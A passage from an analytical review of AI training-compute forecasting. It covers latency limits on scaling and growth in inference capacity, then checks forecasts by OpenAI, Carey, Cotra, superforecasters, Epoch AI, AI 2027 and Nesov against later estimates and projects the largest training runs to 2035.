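Beyond some number of chips, adding more no longer makes the run faster, because even a tiny matrix multiplication takes a minimum time to start and finish, and a message between chips takes a minimum time to arrive. These delays are called latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a multiplication on an A100, and doubled it to 9 microseconds to allow for the network.

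The limit follows from this figure and a few assumptions:

1. A model with 100 blocks does 200 matrix multiplications in sequence on the way forward and 200 on the way back. At 9 microseconds each, a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion steps.
3. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can process 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
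4. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 4.4 × 10^14 parameters.
5. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Latency starts to reduce utilization at about a ninth of this size. It has almost no effect on current runs, in which a single multiplication on one chip typically lasts 1 to 10 milliseconds.

If the largest training runs grow 4x to 5x a year from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, they will reach the H100's utilization limit in late 2027 or early 2028 and the latency limit in 2032 or 2033. Both dates fall within a ten-year projection. No published run is yet large enough to test either limit.

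#### How developers could move the limits

More bandwidth would help first, because bandwidth becomes a problem well before latency does. But in the table, giving all chips fast links raises the H100's limit only 20-fold and cutting latency tenfold raises it only fivefold, while doing both raises it about 2,500-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a tenfold cut in latency close to the most that current technology could achieve.

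Networks have already begun to change in this way. The simulated servers had fast links among eight GPUs, while Nvidia's Blackwell racks have them among 72. That is still far from the hypothetical network, in which any number of chips could communicate at this speed.

Cutting delays tenfold would raise the latency limit on training compute 100-fold. Ten times as many steps would fit into three months, so the model could have ten times the parameters and train on ten times the text. For the same reason, a six-month run could use four times the compute of a three-month run, though developers have reasons to avoid very long runs.

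Better training methods could make a larger difference. Both limits rise roughly with the square of the batch size and fall with the square of the number of layers. If critical batch sizes grow as fast as DeepSeek reported, utilization on H100s would stay high for training runs of up to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic. Developers could also build wider models with fewer layers, but there is little research on how much this would hurt performance.

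The estimates are uncertain because they depend on squared terms. If the batch size is wrong by a factor of three, the limit is wrong by a factor of nine, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their simple formulas could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. The formulas also leave out chip failures, which would be frequent in a cluster of a million GPUs. Their model describes one large run over a body of text, whereas developers now put much more of their compute into post-training.

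Cost may limit training runs before latency does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars. On current trends, developers will encounter the fall in utilization around 10^28 FLOP before they reach the absolute limit.

### When usable capacity grows faster than FLOP/s

Chips can also improve by more than the increase in their peak speed. Running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, depends heavily on memory and communication. An agent builds up a long record of files, messages and earlier steps. The chips store the results of calculations on this record in memory to avoid repeating them, and read those results for every new token.

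*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to measure this kind of work. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once during inference, which means running a trained model. In its standard task, each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The result depends on memory size, memory bandwidth, links between chips and support for low-precision numbers, as well as on peak speed.

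Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total inference capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's 90% range is 4.2x to 5.1x. Peak speed with 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6x, so a forecast that used it to project how many agents the world's chips could run would have been too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year.

Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which accounted for 73% of inference capacity in mid-2026 but only half of peak speed. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200, Nvidia's improved version of the H100. No single specification explains the gain, since the GB300's 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times the H200's and its memory bandwidth about 1.7 times. The GB300 also has twice the memory, can compute with 4-bit numbers, and can share work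 with 71 other chips over fast links.

These are modelled figures, and real software may not reach them. In a test with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. If this shortfall applied to every GB300 and B300 but to no other chip, growth in total capacity would fall from 4.6x to about 3.5x, still above the 2.6x growth in peak speed.

The index also describes only one kind of task. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents vary widely in how much arithmetic they need per unit of memory bandwidth and memory size. A chatbot and an agent that operates a computer could therefore gain very different amounts from the same new chip.

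Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6x growth in total capacity. The gain from the next chip generation also looks smaller. In the model, a chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300, compared with the eightfold gain from the H200 to the GB300.

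## What published forecasts assumed, and how they fared

Forecasts of AI training compute can now be compared with Epoch AI's estimates for real models, mainly GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020), GPT-4 (2 × 10^25, March 2023) and Grok 4 (5 × 10^26, July 2025). Checks of forecasts for late 2026 have to use inputs such as chips, power and spending instead.

### OpenAI's trend

In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. The trend line fitted to the data doubled every 3.43 months. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, took five to six days to train on two gaming GPUs. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program, took 300,000 times as much compute. According to AI Impacts, OpenAI originally compared this growth with "Moore's Law", using House's doubling time of 18 months, which would have given only a 12x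 increase over the same period.

OpenAI's data on training compute were reasonably sound. OpenAI estimated some totals by counting the operations in a model, and others by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilization of one third. The two methods differ by only 7% for AlexNet.

The growth would be hard to sustain because, according to OpenAI, it came mainly from researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Before 2014, most of the results in its data used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. A research group can afford to go from one GPU to 100, but another hundredfold increase takes 10,000.

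OpenAI said that cost and physics would eventually limit growth, and it did not claim that the trend would last a decade. But it said it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon. The largest runs used hardware costing less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman went further and told a US congressional committee that the company expected five more years of the trend with existing technology.

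Five more years of OpenAI's trend would have multiplied the compute of the largest training run by about 180,000. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and GPT-4, nearly five years after Brockman spoke, used about 125 times as much. The trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a post from 2021, found that the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Extended to July 2025, OpenAI's trend would reach about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, more than 40,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

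AlphaGo Zero also used far more training compute than was usual for its time. Training compute grew an average of 2.8x a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, compared with 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, so even a forecaster with the right growth rate would have forecast too high by starting from AlphaGo Zero.

### When the money or the chips would run out

Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could pay for such growth. He used three inputs:

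- The cost of a given amount of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years.
- The largest experiment so far, AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million.
- A technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project.

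If compute grows tenfold a year while hardware improves this slowly, the cost of the largest run rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company would reach its spending limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Carey inverted one of the growth rates, which makes these times 7% to 9% too long. A further thousandfold improvement from specialised chips would add only three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy began to grow extraordinarily fast.

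The assumed hardware trend hardly affected this result. If computing takes 12 years instead of 4 to become ten times cheaper, the date at which a company runs out of money changes by less than a year, because most of the growth has to come from spending either way.

Carey presented his figures as upper bounds, and the trend ended well before companies reached the ceiling. But the ceiling was too low for later years, because it assumed that budgets would stay near their 2018 level. By 2025, Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in one year.

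In *AI and Compute*, a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar argument based on the supply of chips. They wrote that the growth OpenAI had described could not last long, and might already be slowing, because training was expensive and AI chips were scarce. They calculated that if the trend continued to the end of 2025, training a single model would require every GPU in every data centre for three years.

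Later data support the calculation. At 40% utilization, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would complete about 7.5 × 10^29 16-bit operations in three years. OpenAI's trend line, extended from AlphaGo Zero, passes that total in early 2024.

Lohn and Musser were right that a doubling every 3.4 months was impossible to sustain, but it would have been wrong to conclude from their report that rapid growth was nearly over. Training compute rose about 1,700-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Growth slowed from 10x a year to between 4x and 5x, which was still far faster than Moore's law.

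### Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters'

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute the training would take from comparisons with biology, such as the computing done by a human brain. She projected how much compute developers would have by multiplying FLOP per dollar by spending on the largest training run, then adjusting for better algorithms.

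A second set of inputs comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had 169 forecasters, including 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Each relevant question was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their median answers into Cotra's model. The last two rows of the table follow from the growth rates above them.

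| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 for 2025, revised in 2022 to 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 for 2024 |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| **Ten-year growth in FLOP per dollar** | **16x** | **5.4x** |
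| **Ten-year growth in spending** | **16x to 32x** | **2.3x** |

Cotra's inputs differ from the superforecasters' much more on spending than on hardware. Over ten years, she projects three times as much hardware improvement as they do and 7 to 14 times as much spending growth, from a starting point nearly 30 times higher. Hadshar found that spending growth made the largest difference to the model's results. Using all the superforecasters' inputs lowers the model's probability that developers could afford enough compute for transformative AI by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%.

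#### How they chose the numbers

For hardware, Cotra weighed a slow recent trend against a faster one that had lasted much longer, through several changes of technology. She also expected a one-time sixfold gain within five to ten years as designers specialised chips for AI. A factor of about three would come from moving data more efficiently and a factor of two from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Her model caps hardware at 10^24 FLOP per dollar, but reaching that cap would take about half a century at a doubling every 2.5 years, so it doesn't affect a ten-year projection.

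According to Hadshar, Cotra called her hardware forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken" and considered them increasingly doubtful for years after about 2040.

She based her spending forecast on what a transformative model would be worth. She assumed that companies seeking that value would raise spending on one training run to $1 billion by 2025, then double it about every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow as the cost of a run approached 1% of the largest national economy's output, after which spending could grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year.

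Many of the superforecasters instead estimated what the largest run cost at the time and applied a modest multiplier. Some used old hardware data and so predicted future prices higher than those already available.

#### How they fared by 2025

Multiplying Cotra's original inputs gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025, close to the estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, but two errors roughly cancelled. An H100 bought at its 2025 price and run at 40% utilization for two years delivers about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, excluding running costs, so Grok 4's training would have cost about $500 million. Cotra assumed about twice that spending and less than half the real FLOP per dollar.

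In 2022 she raised her starting estimate of FLOP per dollar nearly tenfold. She replaced Nvidia's V100 with the A100, which was two to three times as powerful. She also allowed for the two- to threefold discounts that large companies get and raised her assumed utilization from a third to a half. Together these changes equal about eight years of progress at her own growth rate. Choosing the wrong chip, price or utilization for the starting point can easily cause a larger error than choosing the wrong trend for the next few years.

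The revised figure may have been too high. Hadshar judged it the more accurate forecast because Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already about 4.2 × 10^18, but that estimate was for the best-value GPU. Compared with the H100 calculation above, the revised figure is nearly four times too high, while the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17 is only about 30% too low. While raising this figure, Cotra also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025.

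The superforecasters clearly underestimated spending. They expected $35 million for the end of 2024, and developers had exceeded that by 2023. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but Google had used twice that to train Gemini Ultra a year before the forecast date.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a blog review, also found that Cotra was close on spending and FLOP per dollar. According to the review, her largest error was in estimating algorithmic progress, which she expected to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. That error badly affects her dates for transformative AI but not her forecast of training compute.

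Cotra assumed that training runs would not get longer, which is the one omission the review identifies as affecting her forecast. Given the growth rates in the review, her forecast implies that training compute would rise about 2.8x a year, while the later estimate, which includes longer runs, is 3.6x a year. Longer runs can account for the whole difference.

The forecast is likely to fall further behind. Cotra's hardware and spending trends raise training compute by only about 1.7x to 1.9x a year after 2025. At that rate, compute would grow from 4 × 10^26 at the beginning of 2025 to at most about 1.3 × 10^27 in late 2026. If the largest runs have kept growing 4x to 5x a year since Grok 4, they would use 3 to 4 × 10^27 by then.

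### Epoch AI's projection of the total

Epoch AI's *Projecting Compute Trends* (2022) replaced Cotra's hardware and spending forecasts with a single trend for training compute, which had been doubling about every six months. It assumed that growth would eventually slow to a rate close to Moore's law, doubling about every 20 months.

The change is gradual. At any date, the growth rate is a weighted average of the two:

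> growth rate = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1 − w)

The weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0, more quickly if the fast trend ends early. To estimate when the trend would end, Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with newer data for three cases. In the pessimistic case, weighted 75%, computing gets ten times cheaper every 12 years, and developers could keep up the fast trend for about 8 years. In the middle case, weighted 20%, the same price drop takes 7 years, and the trend could last about 12. In the optimistic case, weighted 5%, the drop takes 4 years, and the trend could last about 18. The middle and optimistic cases also assume gains from specialised chips.

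So even this projection of the total depended on an estimate of its parts. It used hardware prices and budgets to work out when growth would slow, but not to calculate the total directly.

Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths for training compute and obtained a median of 8 × 10^25 FLOP for 2025, with an interval of 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. The median looks good for the start of 2025, since Gemini Ultra had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP about a year earlier. But Grok 4, released in July, used six times the median, well above the interval.

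Epoch AI's median projection for training compute in 2030 is 5 × 10^28 FLOP, with an interval of 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29. Grok 4 has already reached the bottom of that interval, and training compute would need to grow only about 2.7x a year from Grok 4 to reach the median by the start of 2030. Epoch AI described these numbers as projections of past trends, not as its best prediction, and urged caution partly because Moore's law is likely to break down.

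### Forecasts for 2030

#### Checking each input for a limit

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI assumed that training compute would keep growing about 4x a year and asked which constraints could stop that growth. It estimated the largest training run that each constraint alone would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site, 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
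| Power at several linked sites, 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Supply of AI chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The tightest constraint limits the size of a training run, and Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible. Developers would also have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

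Training compute has grown roughly as forecast so far. If it grows 4x a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029. Power has also grown fast enough. The New Carlisle site had 1.1 gigawatts by 2026, which is already within the range expected for the largest site in 2030.

CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, also included cost and hardware limits in a projection to 2042. It assumed no fundamental breakthrough in chips and noted that compute could grow more if someone spent more than private companies could then afford.

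#### Building the forecast from investment

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute of the largest training run by multiplying hardware investment, price-performance and run length. In the median scenario, that compute grows 4.6x a year. The cost of the largest cluster grows about 3x a year and reaches $200 billion by 2030. After that, shortages of power and chips slow investment growth to 20% a year.

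The other two scenarios assume different levels of investment. In the conservative one, the largest cluster costs only $30 billion in 2030 because progress is disappointing. In the aggressive one, investors fund a cluster of about $1 trillion, more than 30 times as much, because they expect AI to automate much of the economy. All three scenarios use the same central trend for price-performance, because Epoch AI found that it affected the results much less than investment did.

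Epoch AI checked the scenarios by adding up the power that all the projected training runs would need. The first versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed an unreasonable amount of power in 2030, so Epoch AI lowered the investment assumed in both.

Companies may already have reached the conservative scenario's level of spending. If costs follow the trend in Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer survey, a machine as large as Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would cost roughly $30 billion. If that estimate is right, the conservative scenario will hold only if the cost of the largest cluster stops rising for about four years.

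#### AI in 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, again extrapolates total compute. It argues that forecasters should assume recent growth will continue unless there is a clear reason why it can't, and looks for such a reason in investment, data, hardware and energy. Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010. If that continues to 2030, the largest run would use about 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models of 2025, and the cluster would again cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI found no single compelling obstacle, but named a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible ones.

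The forecast is only a year old, and its main figure cannot be tested because estimates for 2026 models are missing. Epoch AI projected that the total capacity of leading AI chips, one of the forecast's inputs, would grow 2.3x a year, and it grew 2.6x in the year to late 2026.

#### The compute forecast for AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario of very rapid AI progress, centred on a fictional leading company. Romeo Dean, who wrote its compute forecast, expected chips to become 1.35x more efficient each year and production to grow 1.65x, which together raise the world's AI computing capacity about 2.25x a year. Capacity would rise from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The leading company's computing would grow faster, about 3.4x a year, because its share of the total would rise.

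The hardware forecasts have held up well. Dean's growth rate gives about 19 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by then. The fictional company has 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts of power in late 2025. OpenAI, the largest developer in Epoch AI's data, ended that year with 1.9 gigawatts but only about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

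The scenario was less accurate on the size of training runs. In the scenario, the leading company has released a model trained with 10^27 FLOP by late 2025, about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

### The forecasts side by side

The spending estimates in this table from Carey, Cotra and the superforecasters are for a single training run, while Epoch AI's figures of $200 billion are for buying a cluster that can be used for several runs.

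| Forecast | Hardware | Spending | Projection | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Better AI chips | Room to grow for several years | 10x a year in the short term | Trend ended almost at once |
| Carey, 2018 | 10x cheaper in 4 to 12 years | At most $20 billion to $200 billion a run | Trend ends within 3.5 to 10 years | Right, but it ended sooner |
| Cotra, 2020 | Price halves in 2.5 years | $1 billion in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 | Close, with errors that cancelled |
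| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Price halves in 4.1 years | $35 million in 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 | Too low |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Limited supply of chips | Costs become unsustainable | 3.4-month doubling can't last | Right, but compute still grew 4x to 5x a year |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Only used to time the slowdown | Only used to time the slowdown | 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 | Grok 4 was 6x higher |
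| Epoch AI, 2024 | Limits on chips, power and latency | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030 | On course up to Grok 4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Past trend continues | $200 billion cluster by 2030 | 4.6x a year | No estimates for 2026 models |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Capacity grows 2.3x a year | $200 billion cluster by 2030 | 1,000x by 2030 | Capacity grew 2.6x |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Capacity grows 2.25x a year | Leading company's share rises | 10^27 FLOP in late 2025 | Hardware close, largest known run half as large |

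### Extending the total or multiplying the parts

The trend in total training compute includes growth from causes the forecaster hasn't thought of. Cotra left out run length, which seemed a harmless simplification in 2020, but runs have been getting 1.4 to 1.5 times longer each year, or five to eight times longer over five years. A forecaster who extended the trend would have included that growth without knowing about it. The same applies to growth from tensor cores and from number formats with fewer bits.

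Some general evidence also supports simple extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the first 38 XPT questions with known answers. Individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the group's median forecast did not clearly beat it. But many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which favours extrapolation, and they covered subjects as different as carbon capture and nuclear weapons.

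OpenAI's trend shows most clearly the risk of relying on the total alone. Nothing in the curve indicated that growth was about to slow, but Carey could tell that it had to because he compared the cost of continuing the trend with the largest budgets in the world. Forecasting from separate inputs also lets other people replace an input they disagree with, as Hadshar did with Cotra's model.

A forecast that combines several inputs fails when it leaves one out or gets one badly wrong. Constantin's projection, for example, assumed that the memory bandwidth of a single chip would limit training compute, and it was too low within two years. Errors also multiply, so if three inputs are each too high by a factor of two, the result is too high by a factor of eight. When errors cancel, as they did in Cotra's forecast, the total can be accurate even though the inputs are wrong and will give a poor forecast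 later.

In the forecasts of training compute, assumptions about spending caused larger errors than assumptions about hardware. They account for most of the superforecasters' shortfall, and OpenAI's trend failed because budgets could not rise nearly tenfold every year. Hardware errors were usually smaller and often came from the starting level, which depends on the choice of chip and price. Forecasts of hardware alone have also been wrong. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* gave a range for the ceiling on one chip's speed, and GPUs passed the lower end in less than three years. That ceiling doesn't cap training compute, though, because developers can buy more chips.

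Hardware matters more once developers spend enough to need a large share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a leading training run used about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity while it was running. If capacity grows 2.3x a year, it rises 64-fold in five years. A run of the same length with 1,000 times the compute would then use about 39% of the world's capacity. If capacity grows 2.6x a year, as it recently has, the share would be about 21%. If training compute grew 5x a year, the largest run would use about 3,100 times as much compute after five years. With capacity growing 2.3x a year, all the AI chips in the world would not be enough to finish that run in the same time.

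## What the choice of hardware trend changes over ten years

Wrong assumptions about budgets caused larger errors in past forecasts of training compute than wrong assumptions about hardware did. A projection of the largest training run from 2025 to 2035 shows why, and why hardware could matter much more after 2030.

### A projection to 2035

The projection starts from xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, and uses the economic breakdown:

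> compute in 2035 = compute in 2025 × growth in spending per run × growth in FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI finds that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5x a year. If this continues for three years and inflation-adjusted spending then stays flat for seven, spending will grow by a factor of 3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5, or about 43, over the decade.

The projection uses four rates of hardware growth. The lowest, 3.5% a year, is the older textbook figure for the speed of a single processor core. Nobody proposes it for AI chips, but a forecaster who mistook single-core speed for all computing growth would use it. The next two are Epoch AI's estimates of annual growth in price-performance, 37% across AI chip models and 49% when weighted by spending. The highest is House's doubling every 18 months.

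At 37% a year, FLOP per dollar grows 23x in ten years (1.37^10). Multiplying that by 43 gives 1,000x, and 1,000 times Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10^29 FLOP. The other rows of the table use the same method, and the last one extends the recent growth in training compute for the full ten years.

| Hardware trend | Growth in hardware, ten years | Total growth by mid-2028 | Total growth by mid-2035 | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) |
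|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year | 1.4x | 48x | 60x | 3 × 10^28 |
| 37% a year | 23x | 110x | 1,000x | 5 × 10^29 |
| 49% a year | 54x | 142x | 2,300x | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| 18-month doubling | 102x | 172x | 4,400x | 2.2 × 10^30 |
| No separate trend, total grows 5x a year | – | 125x | 9.8 million x | 5 × 10^33 |

These totals are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that utilization stays constant and that running costs remain the same share of the total.

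In mid-2028, the three faster hardware trends give results within a factor of 1.6 of one another, and extending the total at 5x a year gives a figure between them. A forecaster looking three years ahead would get about the same answer from any of these methods. By 2035, the three trends differ by a factor of 4.4, and the extended total is thousands of times higher than any of them. It is also about 250 times the limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated from delays between chips.

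As long as spending grows 3.5x a year and hardware improves 37% a year, training compute grows 4.8x a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. Hardware accounts for only about a fifth of the doublings. Once spending stops growing, all the growth comes from hardware, and a tenfold increase would take 5 years at House's rate, 5.8 years at 49% a year, 7.3 years at 37% and 67 years at the single-core rate.

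### How much depends on the year spending levels off

Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, according to the rough calculation from the H100's price. The next table uses that figure to show how much the largest run would cost, and how much training compute would grow by 2035, depending on the year in which spending stopped growing.

| Spending levels off in | Cost of the largest run | 3.5% a year | 37% a year | 49% a year | 18-month doubling |
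|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | $1.8 billion | 5x | 80x | 190x | 360x |
| Mid-2027 | $6 billion | 17x | 290x | 660x | 1,200x |
| Mid-2028 | $21 billion | 60x | 1,000x | 2,300x | 4,400x |
| Mid-2029 | $75 billion | 210x | 3,500x | 8,100x | 15,000x |
| Mid-2030 | $260 billion | 740x | 12,000x | 28,000x | 53,000x |

Each extra year of spending growth multiplies the projected training compute by 3.5. Assuming that hardware improves by 49% a year instead of 37% multiplies it by only 2.3 over the decade, about as much as eight months of spending growth. Ending spending growth in 2030 instead of 2026 multiplies the projection by 150, which is more than the 72-fold difference across the full range of hardware trends, including the one for single cores.

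The uncertainty in the 49% trend is larger than the gap between 37% and 49%. After a decade, projections from the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the 49% trend differ by a factor of seven. Even so, spending grows by the same factor in only about 19 months.

How fast spending grows also matters, though less over three years than one might expect. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Over three years, those rates would multiply spending by 64 and 27, and the projection's factor of 43 falls between them. These figures cover all the companies' uses of compute, including serving customers, so they are only a loose guide to the cost of one training run.

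Growth in spending need not stop abruptly either. If spending grew 20% a year after mid-2028 instead of staying flat, the 2035 total would be 3.6 times higher, about the same increase as one more year of fast growth would give. But spending can't keep growing 3.5x a year for the whole decade, because the largest run would then cost about $140 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. The 9.8-million-fold projection therefore requires either spending on that scale or hardware that improves far faster than in any of the four trends.

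### Nesov's argument for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov makes a full argument of this kind in his LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), based on the systems that developers have built or planned. He assumes that a training run lasts three and a half months at 40% utilization.

| Training system | Chips | Speed at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | Training run (FLOP) | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
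| GPT-4's, 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 | not given |
| Those behind Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^26 | $4 to $5 billion |
| OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas, 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^27 | $22 to $28 billion |
| Projected, 2028 | not given | 1.5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^28 | $140 billion |

Speed rises about 160-fold in the four years from GPT-4's system to Abilene, or 3.55x a year. To see how much of this comes from cheaper computing, Nesov compares the cost of complete systems, including buildings and networking. An H100 system costs about $45,000 per chip and a Blackwell system about $55,000, but each Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast. A dollar therefore buys about twice as much speed after two years, or 1.42x as much each year.

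The rest of the growth comes from higher spending. Between the 2024 systems and Abilene, the cost of a system grows 2.35x a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable by then.

When funding stops growing, growth comes only from better price-performance and falls from 3.55x to about 1.4x a year. Computing speed then takes about 3.7 times as long to double. Training systems will become 2,000 times faster in the six years from 2022 to 2028, but at 1.4x a year the next 2,000x will take 22 years, until about 2050.

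His run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 is close to the 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP projected from Grok 4 at 37%. The costs are also consistent. A run of three and a half months uses about 15% of a system's time over two years, and 15% of $140 billion is about $20 billion.

Nesov also doubts that the second 2,000x would improve models as much as the first, because developers will run short of text. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, make better use of compute but need more text, perhaps 240 tokens for each active parameter. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would then need 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed held 36 to 40 trillion. Experiments suggest that training on the same text up to five times works nearly as well as training on an equal amount of new text, but reaching 1,400 trillion tokens would take 14 passes through even a 100-trillion-token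 dataset.

Developers could instead spend the compute on the newer kind of post-training, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. In early 2025, Nesov saw no public evidence that this kept helping as developers did more of it. He pointed to a study in which models with the extra training solved more problems than the original models when each had one or a few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. If that result held generally, the extra training would mostly make a model more reliable at things it could already do.

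Later evidence makes the first successes of this training look less like a one-time gain. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. But we can't tell from the index how much of the difference is due to this training rather than other changes, or whether the same gains would continue at much larger scale.

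Nesov's hardware figures have held up well. His estimate for Abilene equals about 1.1 million H100s, and Colossus 2 had passed that by November 2026. His growth rate of 3.55x a year is close to the 3.3x that Epoch AI finds for the largest single site.

His argument applies only if AI does not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. He wrote in the comments that he did not particularly expect this but could not rule it out.

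### Slower growth, but not only from hardware

Several readers thought that 1.4x a year was too low. One argued that chip sellers' profit margins would fall once investment stopped growing. Nesov replied that margins made up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them would let the same money buy 2.5 times as much computing, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Lengthening training runs from three and a half months to 8.6 months, which Epoch AI considers the longest sensible run, would also provide a one-time gain of about 2.5 times as much compute.

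A commenter on the post broke down the total by the supply of chips instead of money:

> training compute = speed per area of chip × area of chips produced × share used in the run × time

For the next few years, this reader assumed that speed per area would grow 1.35x a year, production 1.65x and the share 1.5x, which multiply to about 3.3x a year. The first two are the rates in the compute forecast for *AI 2027*. The share can't grow indefinitely, and AI chip production has been growing by using factory capacity that other products weren't using. After the slowdown, the reader expected 1.2x a year from better chips and 1.3x from more of them, which multiply to about 1.56x.

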